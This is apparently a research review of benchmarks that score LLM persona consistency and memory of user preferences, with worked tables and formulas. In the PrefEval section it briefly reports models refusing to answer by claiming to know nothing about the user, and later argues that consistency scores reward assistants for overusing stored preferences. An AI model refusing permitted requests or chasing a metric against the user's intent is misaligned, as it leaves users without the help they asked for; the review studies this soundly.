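IC = 2 × cooperativeness × non-contradiction / (cooperativeness + non-contradiction)

An agent that never contradicts itself but answers only one question in five scores 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2 = 0.33. The judge considers all earlier answers together, so it can find contradictions that don't appear in any pair of lines. For example, one agent named its spouse, later said this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the wedding date.

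**External consistency** is the harmonic mean of the rate at which the agent makes checkable claims and the rate at which web evidence does not refute them. **Retest consistency** is the share of the ten opening questions that the agent answers the same way both times.

These are the results for people and five of the eight groups:

| Speaker | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal | External | Retest |
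|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron Personas (synthetic profiles) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Character.ai (commercial role-play service) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Twin 2K 500 (copies of survey respondents) | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Model trained by Abdulhai and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter (model trained on synthetic personas) | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

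On non-contradiction alone, five of the eight groups did better than real people. People scored higher on internal consistency because they also answered the questions. They did not score perfectly on the retest, partly because some replied that they had already answered. Character.ai's agents had the best external score because they made so many claims, even though information on the web refuted more of those claims.

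The model trained for consistency almost never contradicted itself, but it gave a substantive answer only a fifth of the time. Kim and colleagues report that its replies were often irrelevant to the question. One would expect this from a reward that ignores the partner's message, but the experiment cannot show that the reward caused this. It did not test the same model before training, and five of the other groups used Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. An interrogation is also quite different from the conversations this model was trained on.

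PICON gives good evidence on whether an agent contradicts itself, and some on whether it is a usable conversation partner, since a partner should at least answer. It gives no evidence on whether the agent resembles the person described, because the interrogator never sees the persona and the web search covers facts about the world rather than the character's biography. Kim and colleagues also leave out preferences, values and personality because real people are often inconsistent in these. For example, someone can be outgoing and still prefer to stay at home.

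### Can a judge recognize a personality?

Resemblance includes personality, which a judge can score only if it can infer personality from behavior. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can do this. Each item combines a personality description, a conversation and a reply, which fit together in some items but not in others. In the easy set, the mismatched items reverse the trait, for instance from very agreeable to very disagreeable. The hard set uses near misses. For example, when a friend congratulates the character on finishing a book, the agreeable reply is full of gratitude, while the extraverted one thanks the friend and proposes dinner and drinks.

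The usual method is to have the judge rate the fit from 1 to 5. The researchers' alternative, PRISM, splits the task into three aspects: what the speaker is trying to do, how they relate to the other person, and their style of language. For each aspect *d*, an evaluator model has to choose between A (fits the persona), B (unclear) and C (does not fit). PRISM reads off the probability *q* that the model gives to A and averages the three:

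S = (1/3) × Σ *q*_d(A)

The table shows how often the fitting combination scored higher than a misfit, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 50%. The human figures come from three annotators and 50 groups of replies per set.

| Evaluator | Reversed traits | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, direct rating | 70.9% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 93.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5, direct rating | 85.9% | 71.7% |
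| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4, direct rating | 98.5% | 78.9% |
| People, direct rating | 99.6% | 90.5% |

Strong judges can tell opposite personalities apart almost perfectly, but they do much worse than people on near misses. Li and colleagues emphasize a stricter measure, which requires the fitting combination to score higher than every misfit in its group. On this measure, Qwen2.5 with PRISM reached 68.2% on near misses, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.4. Much of this gap is probably due to ties, which count as failures. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 often tie, whereas probabilities rarely do. When ties get half credit, the two methods are only two points apart.

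The human results also raise doubts about the near misses. On the strict measure, people were right in 75% of groups. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, was 0.57, compared with 0.69 for reversed traits. A reply that proposes a thank-you dinner is hardly disagreeable, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

In a second human check, the annotators marked which of the three aspects were wrong in each of 450 replies. The aspect PRISM scored lowest was among those marked in 63% of near misses and 75% of replies with reversed traits, so PRISM is a rough guide to what is wrong with a reply. It also needs the evaluator's probabilities, so the researchers ran it only on open models. Direct ratings have a different weakness. They shifted when the scale went from five points to seven.

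### When there is no one to compare with

Researchers can check a judge's verdict on a famous character against what is known about that character, but they can't do this for a simulated user based on a single anonymous chat. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare the simulated user with its own self-description.

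In one test, a model playing a character fills in an 18-item personality questionnaire five times, and the median is its score, from 1 to 5, on each of six traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness. The model then makes choices in 30 everyday situations, where every option has a fixed score, and answers 18 open questions about its behavior. An LLM judge scores these answers. Consistency is the correlation between the self-description and the behavior across the six traits. It is high if a character who claims to be more respectful than assertive also acts that way.

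Zhang and colleagues tested four open models (GLM-5.1, Hy3-preview, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) on 200 anonymous chats and on 75 well-known people and fictional characters whose personalities had been rated by an online community. When the persona stated the character's traits, the model's behavior correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 with the model's self-description and at 0.84 to 0.91 with the community's ratings. When the model had only some of the character's dialogue, these correlations fell to 0.65 to 0.78 and 0.47 to 0.55, respectively. With less information, the models still behaved fairly consistently with their self-descriptions but matched the community's view of the character less closely.

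The size of this gap is uncertain. The community's votes are imprecise, which lowers the behavior's correlation with the community's ratings, and the self-description and the behavior come from the same model, which probably raises the correlation between them. Still, both measures ranked the five ways of describing a character in nearly the same order, but for individual characters, agreement with the self-description correlated with agreement with the community's ratings at only 0.29 to 0.44.

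The test therefore supports the claim that a model's personality is consistent, but it does not test whether its facts are. It is only weak evidence that the model resembles the person it simulates, and it does not measure how the model behaves in conversation, because the simulated person only answers questionnaires and prompts.

For the anonymous chats, models were usually more consistent when they received a written profile of the user instead of the chat itself. Hy3-preview's correlation on one set of chats rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the profile may gather scattered clues about the user's personality, or that it may drop individual details and leave a simpler character that is easier to play. If the profile does simplify the character, the score would rise even as the simulation became less like the user.

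## How do benchmarks score whether an assistant follows a user's preferences?

Many requests have nothing to do with a given preference, so to test whether an assistant follows it, researchers first need a request where the preference is relevant.

PrefEval, which several later benchmarks build on, contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a query (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*). Every query is chosen so that an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference. In one pair, the user always avoids floral patterns and asks for fashionable spring dresses. In another, the user will only drive electric cars and wants a car with luxury and performance.

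### How Zhao and colleagues built PrefEval

Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, generated about 10,000 pairs of preferences and queries in 20 everyday topics such as travel, shopping and pets. Human labelers and language models then removed pairs whose query contradicted the preference outright, already agreed with it, or could not be answered for lack of information. Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer the queries without seeing the preference, and prioritized pairs where the answers often violated it. They then picked about 50 pairs per topic by hand.

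An assistant that forgets everything about its user will fail most of PrefEval, because the researchers looked for queries on which it would fail. An accuracy of 10% therefore doesn't mean that the assistant gets nine out of ten everyday requests wrong.

Each preference comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 items. For a user with a severe gluten intolerance they look like this:

- **Explicit:** the user says in one sentence that they avoid restaurants serving food with gluten.
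- **Choice-based:** the user asks for lunch options near the office. The assistant offers a salad bar, a sandwich shop, an Italian restaurant and a pub. The user takes the salad bar and says the others don't work for them.
- **Persona-driven:** a school librarian spends several turns planning a reading event and mentions in passing that they like places with a gluten-free snack.

The choice-based form is the least certain of the three. Someone who wants a light lunch might also pick the salad bar, and Zhao and colleagues concede that a choice does not always reveal the preference behind it.

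The researchers separate the preference from the query with unrelated turns from real conversations between people and chatbots. Ten turns come to about 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and 300 turns to about 100,000. The preference normally comes first and the query last. In a side experiment with 100 turns, two Claude models followed preferences noticeably less often when the preferences appeared in the middle of the conversation.

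### Four yes-or-no checks

In the main task, the model writes a free reply to the query. Claude 3 Sonnet then judges the reply in four separate checks:

1. **Violation:** does the reply recommend something that goes against the preference?
2. **Acknowledgment:** does it mention or assume any user preference, whether or not it is the right one?
3. **Hallucination:** does the preference it mentions differ from the real one?
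4. **Helpfulness:** does it give specific, relevant suggestions without apologizing for not remembering the user?

Certain combinations of answers make up four types of error. Zhao and colleagues introduce their paper with a user who says they don't like jazz and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans, where jazz is a main attraction. Here are six possible replies to that user (the wording is invented) and their results under the paper's rules:

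| Reply | Violates? | Acknowledges? | Hallucinates? | Helpful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See the French Quarter, then a jazz show at Preservation Hall." | Yes | No | – | Yes | Preference-unaware violation |
| "As a jazz lover, you should start at Preservation Hall." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Preference hallucination violation |
| "Since you don't like jazz, take a food tour. Finish at a jazz club." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Inconsistency violation |
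| "I'm sorry, I don't know your preferences. What do you enjoy?" | No | No | – | No | Unhelpful response |
| "Since jazz isn't your thing, try a food tour and a swamp cruise." | No | Yes | No | Yes | Correct |
| "Try a food tour and a swamp cruise." | No | No | – | Yes | Correct |

Accuracy is the share of replies with none of the four errors. The last reply passes even though it never mentions jazz, so a model doesn't have to show that it remembers the preference. A model could also pass by luck, so the researchers chose queries where that rarely happens.

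The violation check allows a reply to include an option that could conflict with the preference, as long as the reply acknowledges the preference and explains how to avoid the conflict. For example, the reply could suggest that this user visit the French Quarter in the morning, before the clubs open.

No error type covers a reply that both violates the preference and is unhelpful, such as "I'm sorry, I don't remember your tastes, but Preservation Hall has great jazz." Read literally, the rules would count it as correct. The judge's instructions also define a violation as a recommendation made with no acknowledgment of the preference, which would exclude inconsistency violations. The judge still labeled many replies as inconsistency violations, so it evidently did not apply the definition literally.

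Zhao and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators on 100 replies for each form of preference. The judge and the annotators agreed 92% to 97% of the time on whether a reply was correct, and 86% to 98% of the time on the individual checks.

The score mainly measures whether the reply is consistent with the user's preference, which the violation check tests by comparing the two. The helpfulness check adds a low bar for usefulness. It requires specific and relevant suggestions, but a mediocre itinerary passes as easily as an excellent one.

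### The effect of a one-line reminder

Models followed explicit preferences about 80% of the time when no unrelated turns separated the preference from the query, but less than 30% of the time after five such turns. The table gives accuracy after ten turns, averaged over the 20 topics. For the "reminder" column, the researchers added a line after the query asking for "an answer that is consistent with my preference". For the "retrieval" column, they gave the model the query and the five earlier exchanges most similar to it.

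| Model | No help | Reminder | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13% | 99% | 92% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16% | 92% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12% | 46% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 90% | 91% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15% | 93% | 91% |

The paper's best-known claim is that accuracy falls below 10% for most models at ten turns. The table shows that this figure is a little too low for explicit preferences, averaged over all topics. It fits nearly all the averages for the two implicit forms, which lie between 6% and 11%. It also fits restaurant recommendations, the only topic on which Zhao and colleagues tested the strongest models of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored 7% there without help, but o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 50%.

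So the models could nearly always find and apply the preference, at least over short distances, but they didn't do so unasked. Zhao and colleagues call the missing ability proactiveness. The error types support this, since most failures without help were preference-unaware violations. These became rarer with the reminder and other prompts, but models sometimes made up a preference or refused to answer, claiming to know nothing about the user.

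A reminder helps the model recall a preference, but it also shows that a stored preference is relevant to the query, which an assistant in real use would have to work out for itself. In PrefEval, every query has a relevant preference, so the advice to apply it can't mislead. The next section discusses whether this makes the test reward the wrong habit.

Over long conversations the reminder was much less reliable. On the restaurant topic, these were the scores with the reminder:

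| Model | 10 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 2% |

Retrieval held up better. At 300 turns, Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 70% with retrieval and 55% with the reminder over all topics.

The ranking clearly doesn't depend only on general ability. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than the older Claude 3 Sonnet, which reached 96% on restaurants, and Llama 3 70B did worse than the much smaller Llama 3 model. Some of this may be due to how replies are worded, since a reply that opens by regretting its lack of memory fails the helpfulness check even if good suggestions follow.

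Implicit preferences were harder to follow. With the reminder, Claude 3 Haiku scored 92% on explicit preferences, compared with 80% on choice-based implicit preferences and 61% on persona-driven ones.

### More preferences, and training on them

Zhao and colleagues found that models followed a user's first preference more often when other, unrelated preferences were scattered through the conversation. Even a preference that conflicted with the one being tested helped, compared with having no second preference. The researchers suspect that repeated talk of likes and dislikes makes a model attend more to all of them. If so, PrefEval's usual setup, with a single preference at the start of a long and otherwise impersonal conversation, is harder than a chat with a user who talks about themselves a lot.

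Models can also learn to follow preferences without a reminder. Zhao and colleagues took replies that Mistral 7B had written with the reminder and trained the same model to produce them without it, using 80% of the topics. On the remaining topics it then did better than with retrieval, previously its best method. The training data contained only explicit preferences, but the implicit forms improved too:

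| Topic and form (5 turns) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, persona-driven | 2% | 55% |
| Restaurants, choice-based | 4% | 14% |
| Hotels, persona-driven | 15% | 74% |
| Hotels, choice-based | 11% | 52% |

The gain was largest when the user stated the preference in the conversation. It was smaller when the assistant had to infer the preference from a choice among four options, especially for restaurants.

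### A weakness of multiple choice

PrefEval's second task is multiple choice, which is cheaper because it needs no judge. The model gets the query with four options, three of which violate the preference, and must pick the one that suits it. Results on the two tasks correlated at 0.73 across models, methods and conversation lengths, and Zhao and colleagues recommend the multiple-choice task to researchers who can't afford a judge.

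Scores are higher on the multiple-choice test. At 3,000 tokens and without help, the six models in the first results table picked the right option 42% to 74% of the time, compared with 10% to 17% for free replies. Guessing would give 25%. The options may also give the answer away. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own benchmark, RealPref. A user who finds gym routines dull asks how to stay active, and the options are gym classes, a structured home program, a weightlifting schedule and community dance events. Three of the four are routine workouts, so the dance events stand out even to someone who knows nothing about the user.

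Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can guess the right answer from the options by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the questions without any conversation history. It did better than chance on multiple choice, but was close to chance when it saw only one option at a time and had to judge whether it was suitable. Guessing is easiest for dislikes, because the three wrong options all have to contain the disliked thing and the right one doesn't. PrefEval also sets one right option against three similar wrong ones, so its multiple-choice scores are probably somewhat inflated as well.

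### What has changed since early 2025

All these PrefEval scores are for models from 2024 or earlier, and the leaderboard reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *PrefEval Benchmark* lists the same ten models. Later work has improved the methods used with these models. For example, *PREF* (2025) reports that its method brought Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku to 92% to 97% on PrefEval's implicit multiple-choice questions, up from 27% to 37% without help and 84% to 91% with the reminder.

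RealPref better shows how newer models perform, because it uses PrefEval's construction rule and Guo and colleagues tested it on models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In free replies, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored well above the other five models, but their scores also fell the most as the conversation grew longer or the user became less explicit. Guo and colleagues think the others declined less because they rarely used the preferences to begin with. A reminder still helped every model. The strongest models are now more likely to bring up a preference unprompted, but models still sometimes fail to follow preferences they are able to follow. Each result comes from a single run.

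### RealPref: credit for mentioning the preference

RealPref has 100 invented users, each with a profile, a list of life events and ten preferences. GPT-4.1 generated most of the material, and the researchers checked it by hand. The conversations reveal each preference in one of four ways, from a plain statement to hints that must be combined across several sessions. In one example of the hardest form, the user plans to try the gym and later reports enjoying a flash mob more than any workout, but never states a preference. Total conversation length ranges from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens.

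Where PrefEval gives a pass or a fail, RealPref has Claude Sonnet 4 award three scores from 1 to 5:

- **Preference awareness:** does the reply state the preference correctly and build on it?
- **Preference alignment:** do the suggestions fit the preference?
- **Answer quality:** is the reply specific and constructive?

RealPref gives a reply a 5 for awareness or alignment only if it is "consistently centered on the preference". In the New Orleans example, the reply with the food tour and swamp cruise but no mention of jazz would pass PrefEval. RealPref would give it a 1 for awareness, because it doesn't mention the preference, and a 4 for alignment.

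The difference is greater for things the user likes. RealPref defines a positive preference as liking something without disliking the alternatives, yet a reply that offers only alternatives gets at most 3 for alignment. RealPref has no item about the user who likes strong rhythm and wants audio to fall asleep to, but on its scales the rain sounds would score 1 for awareness and 3 for alignment, while the playlist with the heavy beat could get 5 for both. The judge could mark the playlist down for keeping people awake only in the score for answer quality.

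RealPref also tests whether models extend preferences to new areas. Each user has three "generalized" preferences that never come up in conversation, and the model has to infer them from the others. One user likes street food and fusion cuisine, stays in quirky hotels and experiments with unusual makeup. When she asks about films, the right answer is to recommend independent or experimental ones, because her other preferences suggest she values originality. Models did worse on these questions than on questions about the original preferences.

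It is debatable whether the models should have done better. Guo and colleagues warn against inferring preferences across unrelated areas and allow only inferences between neighboring ones, such as from work emails to project reports. Street food and cinema seem less closely related than that. Human testers given the user's other preferences can often guess the intended option, and the researchers used such tests to check their items. But this shows only that the intended option is easy to guess, since a real person who loves street food may well enjoy blockbusters.

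### Profiles that change, and tasks with simulated users

PrefEval and RealPref test preferences that stay valid. But people change their minds, and an assistant that relies on an outdated preference can be as wrong as one that remembers nothing. PersonaMem, presented in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), tests this with 20 invented people whose traits and preferences change as things happen to them. It has over 180 interaction histories of up to 60 sessions and about 6,000 query-reply pairs. Its seven kinds of query include recalling a fact, keeping up with changes, and advising the user in a new situation. A reply is correct if it fits the person's profile at that point in the history.

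Even in what PersonaMem calls its generation task, the model receives four finished replies rather than writing its own, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Guo and colleagues object that this is still multiple choice, and that it can't be run on commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) summarizes the first version's main result, that even the best models of the time had trouble using long histories and adapting when preferences changed. The second version focuses on preferences that users reveal only indirectly, in more realistic conversations. It also adds sensitive information about users, which is absent from all three benchmarks in its comparison, including PrefEval. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) builds its profiles from the social media activity of 200 real users.

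PersonaLens (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on tasks rather than single queries. One language model plays a user with a profile and works through a task with the assistant. Another judges how well the assistant personalized its help and whether it completed the task. The assistants varied widely in how well they personalized.

HiCUPID, from *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants* (Mok, Kim and colleagues, 2025), includes a small Llama model that judges replies and closely reproduces human preferences between them. This makes scoring cheap and repeatable. PersoBench (Afzoon, Naseem and colleagues, 2024) uses existing persona datasets to test whether language models can write replies that fit both the persona and the conversation. The replies were fluent and varied, but they were much less satisfactory in how well they fit the persona and the conversation.

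### AlpsBench: memories from real conversations

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations because invented users tend to state their preferences more clearly than real ones, and conversations written by language models resemble each other. It takes 2,500 conversations of 6 to 249 turns from WildChat, a collection of chats between people and chatbots. DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted facts and preferences from them, and human annotators checked the results. GPT-5.2, rather than real users, wrote the test queries, each related to a particular stored memory.

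AlpsBench tests four steps separately: extracting memories, updating them, retrieving the right one, and using it in a reply. It scores extraction by F1, computed over matching memories instead of matching words. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest at 0.674, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.672. DeepSeek may have had a small advantage, since the reference memories began as its output and it also served as the judge.

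In the retrieval task, models had to find the one relevant memory among up to 1,000 random ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still found it about 95% of the time. Two standard search methods, of a kind many memory systems use, found it only 21% and 49% of the time. Because there was always one relevant memory, the task doesn't test whether a system correctly retrieves nothing when no memory is relevant.

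In the last step, a judge decides whether the reply meets the item's requirement. Some items require the model to use a fact about the user, and others to follow a preference or respect a constraint the user set earlier. A separate score from 1 to 5 covers emotional tact. The most unusual items test what Xiao and colleagues call virtual-reality awareness. People often role-play with chatbots, and what they say in character isn't true of them. If a middle-aged professional once played a student and now asks for help with a résumé, the assistant has to leave out the student's details.

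The table shows the share of items each model got right in three categories:

| Model | Uses facts about the user | Follows preferences | Ignores role-play facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 75% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Max | 62% | 70% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59% | 65% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 70% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 50% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | 18% | 73% |

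Gemini 3 Flash was the best at using stored information about the user and among the worst at leaving out information it should not use. Llama 4 Maverick showed the opposite pattern, but this is weak evidence of restraint, because a model that seldom uses any stored information will also seldom use the wrong kind. Without the last column, the benchmark would have ranked Gemini first and Claude fifth. The two abilities do not always trade off against each other. GPT-5.2 did fairly well on all three measures, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly on the last without doing well on the others.

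Xiao and colleagues then attached seven memory systems to GPT-4.1 mini. One of them, EverMemOS, raised the model's score for using facts from 41% to 72% and for following preferences from 50% to 79%. But all seven made the model worse at ignoring role-play facts. It scored 26% on this alone, 22% with the best memory system, and 17% with EverMemOS. The researchers call this "personalization bias", meaning that the model relies too much on a memory once it is in the input.

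Careless storage doesn't seem to be the explanation. In the first task, 95% of what EverMemOS extracted matched no reference memory, but Mem0, the system with the highest precision, did no better with role-play facts (16%). All seven systems also started from low scores, so the differences between them are small. The judge agreed with human experts in 83% of cases on this task, which is enough to support the large gaps between models but leaves some doubt about differences of a few percentage points.

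*ZifaMem* (2026) counts only 100 of these items in the public part of AlpsBench, compared with 492 on following preferences and 114 on using facts about the user. The student's details were never true of the professional, so the model has to recognize fiction, but it doesn't have to recognize when a real preference, such as a liking for strong rhythm, is irrelevant to the present request.

The table below compares the designs. For PersonaLens and PersoBench, the last column draws on the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, which covers only role-play facts.

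| Benchmark | Source of user data | Scorer | Criterion | Must the model ever ignore a preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | Generated preferences, filtered by people; real chats as filler | LLM judge with four checks, or multiple choice | Consistency, plus basic helpfulness | No; every query calls for the preference |
| PersonaMem, versions 1 and 2 | Generated profiles and conversations | Choice among finished replies (version 1) | Consistency with the current profile | Yes, if a newer preference has replaced it |
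| PersonaLens | Generated profiles, played by a language model | LLM judge | Consistency, plus success at the task | Not role-play facts |
| PersoBench | Existing persona datasets | Automatic measures | Consistency with the persona and the conversation | Not role-play facts |
| RealPref | Generated profiles and conversations | LLM judge with three scales, multiple choice, true or false | Consistency, with extra credit for centering on the preference; quality scored separately | No; every query calls for the preference |
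| AlpsBench | Real conversations, with generated queries | LLM judge | Mostly consistency | Yes, if it came from role-play |

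## Why might scoring by stored preferences reward the wrong behaviour?

Most of these benchmarks include no requests to which a user's real, current preference is irrelevant, so a model that brings up the user's tastes at every opportunity can do very well on them. Feng and colleagues argue that the consistency criterion itself is mistaken, because a stored memory may be irrelevant to the user's true intent or conflict with it. They say researchers should evaluate whether a reply is consistent with that intent, rather than solely whether it is consistent with the memory.

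### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A good reply serves what the user wants from the present request.
2. A stored preference can be irrelevant to what the user wants from that request, or conflict with it.
3. The consistency criterion compares the reply with the stored preferences, so it gives credit for using a preference whether or not the user wants it used.
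4. Therefore, some replies score well under the consistency criterion and serve the user badly.
5. Developers choose and train models by their scores.
6. Therefore, scoring by consistency encourages assistants to overuse stored preferences.

Feng and colleagues make the argument in steps 1 to 4. Steps 5 and 6 go beyond their argument, but are needed to conclude that a flawed measure leads to a flawed assistant.

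For step 1, Feng and colleagues appeal to the interface design rule that a system should not let a user's past preferences override what the user wants now. For step 2, they point out that memories are sparse and fragmentary, and so oversimplify the user, and that many requests are unrelated to anything in them. In one of their examples, a user who likes challenging routes asks for a weekend drive suitable for children, and GPT-4.1 suggests three kilometers of unpaved gravel road and a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall.

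Step 3 applies more to some benchmarks than to others. The C-Score and RealPref's awareness scale give points for bringing up the persona or preference, so they reward overuse. PrefEval mostly penalizes violations, so bringing up a preference needlessly doesn't change a model's score.

### One hundred requests

Suppose that a user who likes strong rhythm makes 100 requests for something to listen to. In 20 cases, the user wants this taste to shape the reply. In the other 80, it should play no part, because the user wants to fall asleep, say, or is choosing music for a grandmother's birthday. (All the numbers are invented.)

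Under the consistency criterion, a reply passes here if it uses the preference. Under a strict intent criterion, it passes if it uses the preference when the user wants that and leaves it out otherwise. Three simple policies then score as follows:

| Policy | Consistency score | Intent score |
|---|---|---|
| Always apply the preference | 100 | 20 |
| Never apply it | 0 | 80 |
| Apply it exactly when the user wants it | 20 | 100 |

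The ideal assistant gets only 20 points for consistency, because it leaves the preference out 80 times.

More generally, let *s* be the share of requests that call for the preference, *h* the rate at which the assistant applies it to those requests, and *f* the rate at which it applies it to the others. Then

consistency score = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

intent score = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *f*)

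Both scores increase with *h*. The only difference is that *f*, the rate of needless use, raises the consistency score and lowers the intent score by the same amount.

The table also shows a weakness of the intent score. An assistant with no memory gets 80 points, only because most of the requests don't call for the preference. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by measuring the difference *h* − *f*. An assistant that always applies the preference and one that never applies it both score 0, and the ideal assistant scores 100 percentage points.

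A strict intent criterion can also be too harsh. In another example from Feng and colleagues, a parent who plays competitive video games asks for crafts to calm a restless child. GPT-4.1 suggested puzzles, origami, clay and painted stones, which all fit the request, but it mentioned the gaming at the start and end. This reply would fail the strict criterion, as would the gravel road example, although the parent would probably be only a little annoyed.

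### Three kinds of assistant

Feng and colleagues describe how an assistant should decide when a preference matters using Rational Speech Acts, a mathematical theory of how listeners work out what a speaker means. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) illustrates the theory with two cartoon figures, one wearing only glasses and the other wearing glasses and a hat. The speaker, Alex, has one of them in mind and says "glasses". Both figures wear glasses, so a listener who relies only on literal meaning has to guess.

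A pragmatic listener also considers what else Alex could have said. Suppose the only other option was "hat". Then "glasses" was the only true word for the figure without a hat, while "hat" would have been clearer for the figure with one. The theory assumes that speakers choose each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would then guess right. For the figure with the hat, this chance is 1/2 after "glasses" and 1 after "hat", so Alex would say "glasses" a third of the time. The probability that Alex means the figure without a hat is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.

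Feng and colleagues apply the idea to requests and distinguish three levels of assistant:

| Assistant | How it infers the intent | Likely reply to the request for sleep audio |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | From the match between the request and a possible intent, and from what people in general want | Rain sounds |
| Literal | From the match between the request, the memory and a possible intent, and from what this user tends to want | Fast tracks with a heavy beat |
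| Pragmatic | From how likely this user would be to word the request this way with a given intent, and from what this user tends to want | Rain sounds |

The assistant without a memory gets the sleep request right, but it would also recommend steak to a vegetarian. The literal assistant adds to the model's input any stored preference that resembles the request, which biases the reply toward that preference. The pragmatic assistant also uses the memory, but it uses the wording of the request to help decide whether a preference applies.

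### The sleep request in numbers

The pragmatic assistant's inference follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

*P*(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *i*, *m*) × *P*(*i* | *m*)

The last term is the prior, the probability of an intent given the memory, before the assistant has read the request *q*. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that a user with this intent and memory would word the request as *q*. The posterior is their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible intents add up to 1.

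Take the user who likes strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to. Suppose that this user wants the usual taste in 70% of audio requests and something else in 30%. Someone who wants a heavy beat will rarely ask for help falling asleep, so the likelihood of this wording is 0.05 for the usual taste. For a different taste it is 0.6. (These numbers are also invented, and the likelihoods don't have to add up to 1.)

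| Intent | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual taste | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Something else | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

The posterior probability of the usual taste is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.18), or about 0.16, so the request turned the preference from a good guess into a bad one.

If the same user had only asked for some music, the wording would have been about equally likely with either intent, so the posterior would have stayed at 0.7 and the assistant should have chosen music with a strong rhythm. With this prior, the assistant should go against the stored preference only if the wording is at least 7/3 times as likely under the other intent. In the sleep example, it is 12 times as likely.

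The method that Feng and colleagues built, RP-Reasoner, doesn't calculate any of these probabilities. Its possible intents are three roles that a preference can have:

- **Ignore:** the preference should have no influence, like a fondness for the color blue when the user wants a reading list.
- **Support:** it can improve the reply but isn't required, like a taste for spicy food when the user asks for restaurants.
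- **Dominate:** it has to control the reply, like vegetarianism when the user orders food.

RP-Reasoner has a language model rank the roles twice, once by how well they fit the wording of the request and once by how plausible they are for this user. It then adds each role's two ranks, picks the role with the lowest sum and breaks ties at random.

Ranks discard the size of the differences. The sleep example has only two intents, and the usual taste would come first in one ranking and last in the other. The rank sums would tie, so the method would in effect choose at random, even though the formula favors one intent by 0.84 to 0.16. In practice, the prompt for the plausibility ranking also includes the request, so the model can put Ignore first in both rankings. This probably helps, but the ranking is then no longer a prior. RP-Reasoner is best seen as a prompting method inspired by the formula.

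A more basic worry about the likelihood is that the theory works only if the listener's reasoning matches the speaker's. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) explains that a speaker's choice of words depends on what they think the listener knows. A vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas without mentioning her diet may be trusting the assistant to remember it. If so, an assistant that assumes she would have mentioned her diet if it mattered tonight will wrongly conclude that she is willing to eat meat.

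Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied how a robot can learn a person's goals from what the person does. People who want the robot to succeed may choose especially informative actions, and a robot that takes this into account can learn more from them. But the robot may be wrong about whether people are doing this. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff, it is safer to assume that they aren't. The proof suggests that an assistant shouldn't read too much into how a user phrases a request. "Literal" means something different here than it does for Feng and colleagues, and the proof doesn't support pasting preferences into the input. The argument about scoring doesn't depend on the pragmatic method, since steps 1 to 4 would hold even if no assistant could infer intent well.

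### Is the criterion at fault, or the choice of items?

Feng and colleagues classify all 3,000 PrefEval items as Dominate. This makes *s* equal to 1 in the formulas above, so the terms with *f* disappear and both scores equal *h*. Scoring by consistency rather than by intent therefore makes little difference on these items.
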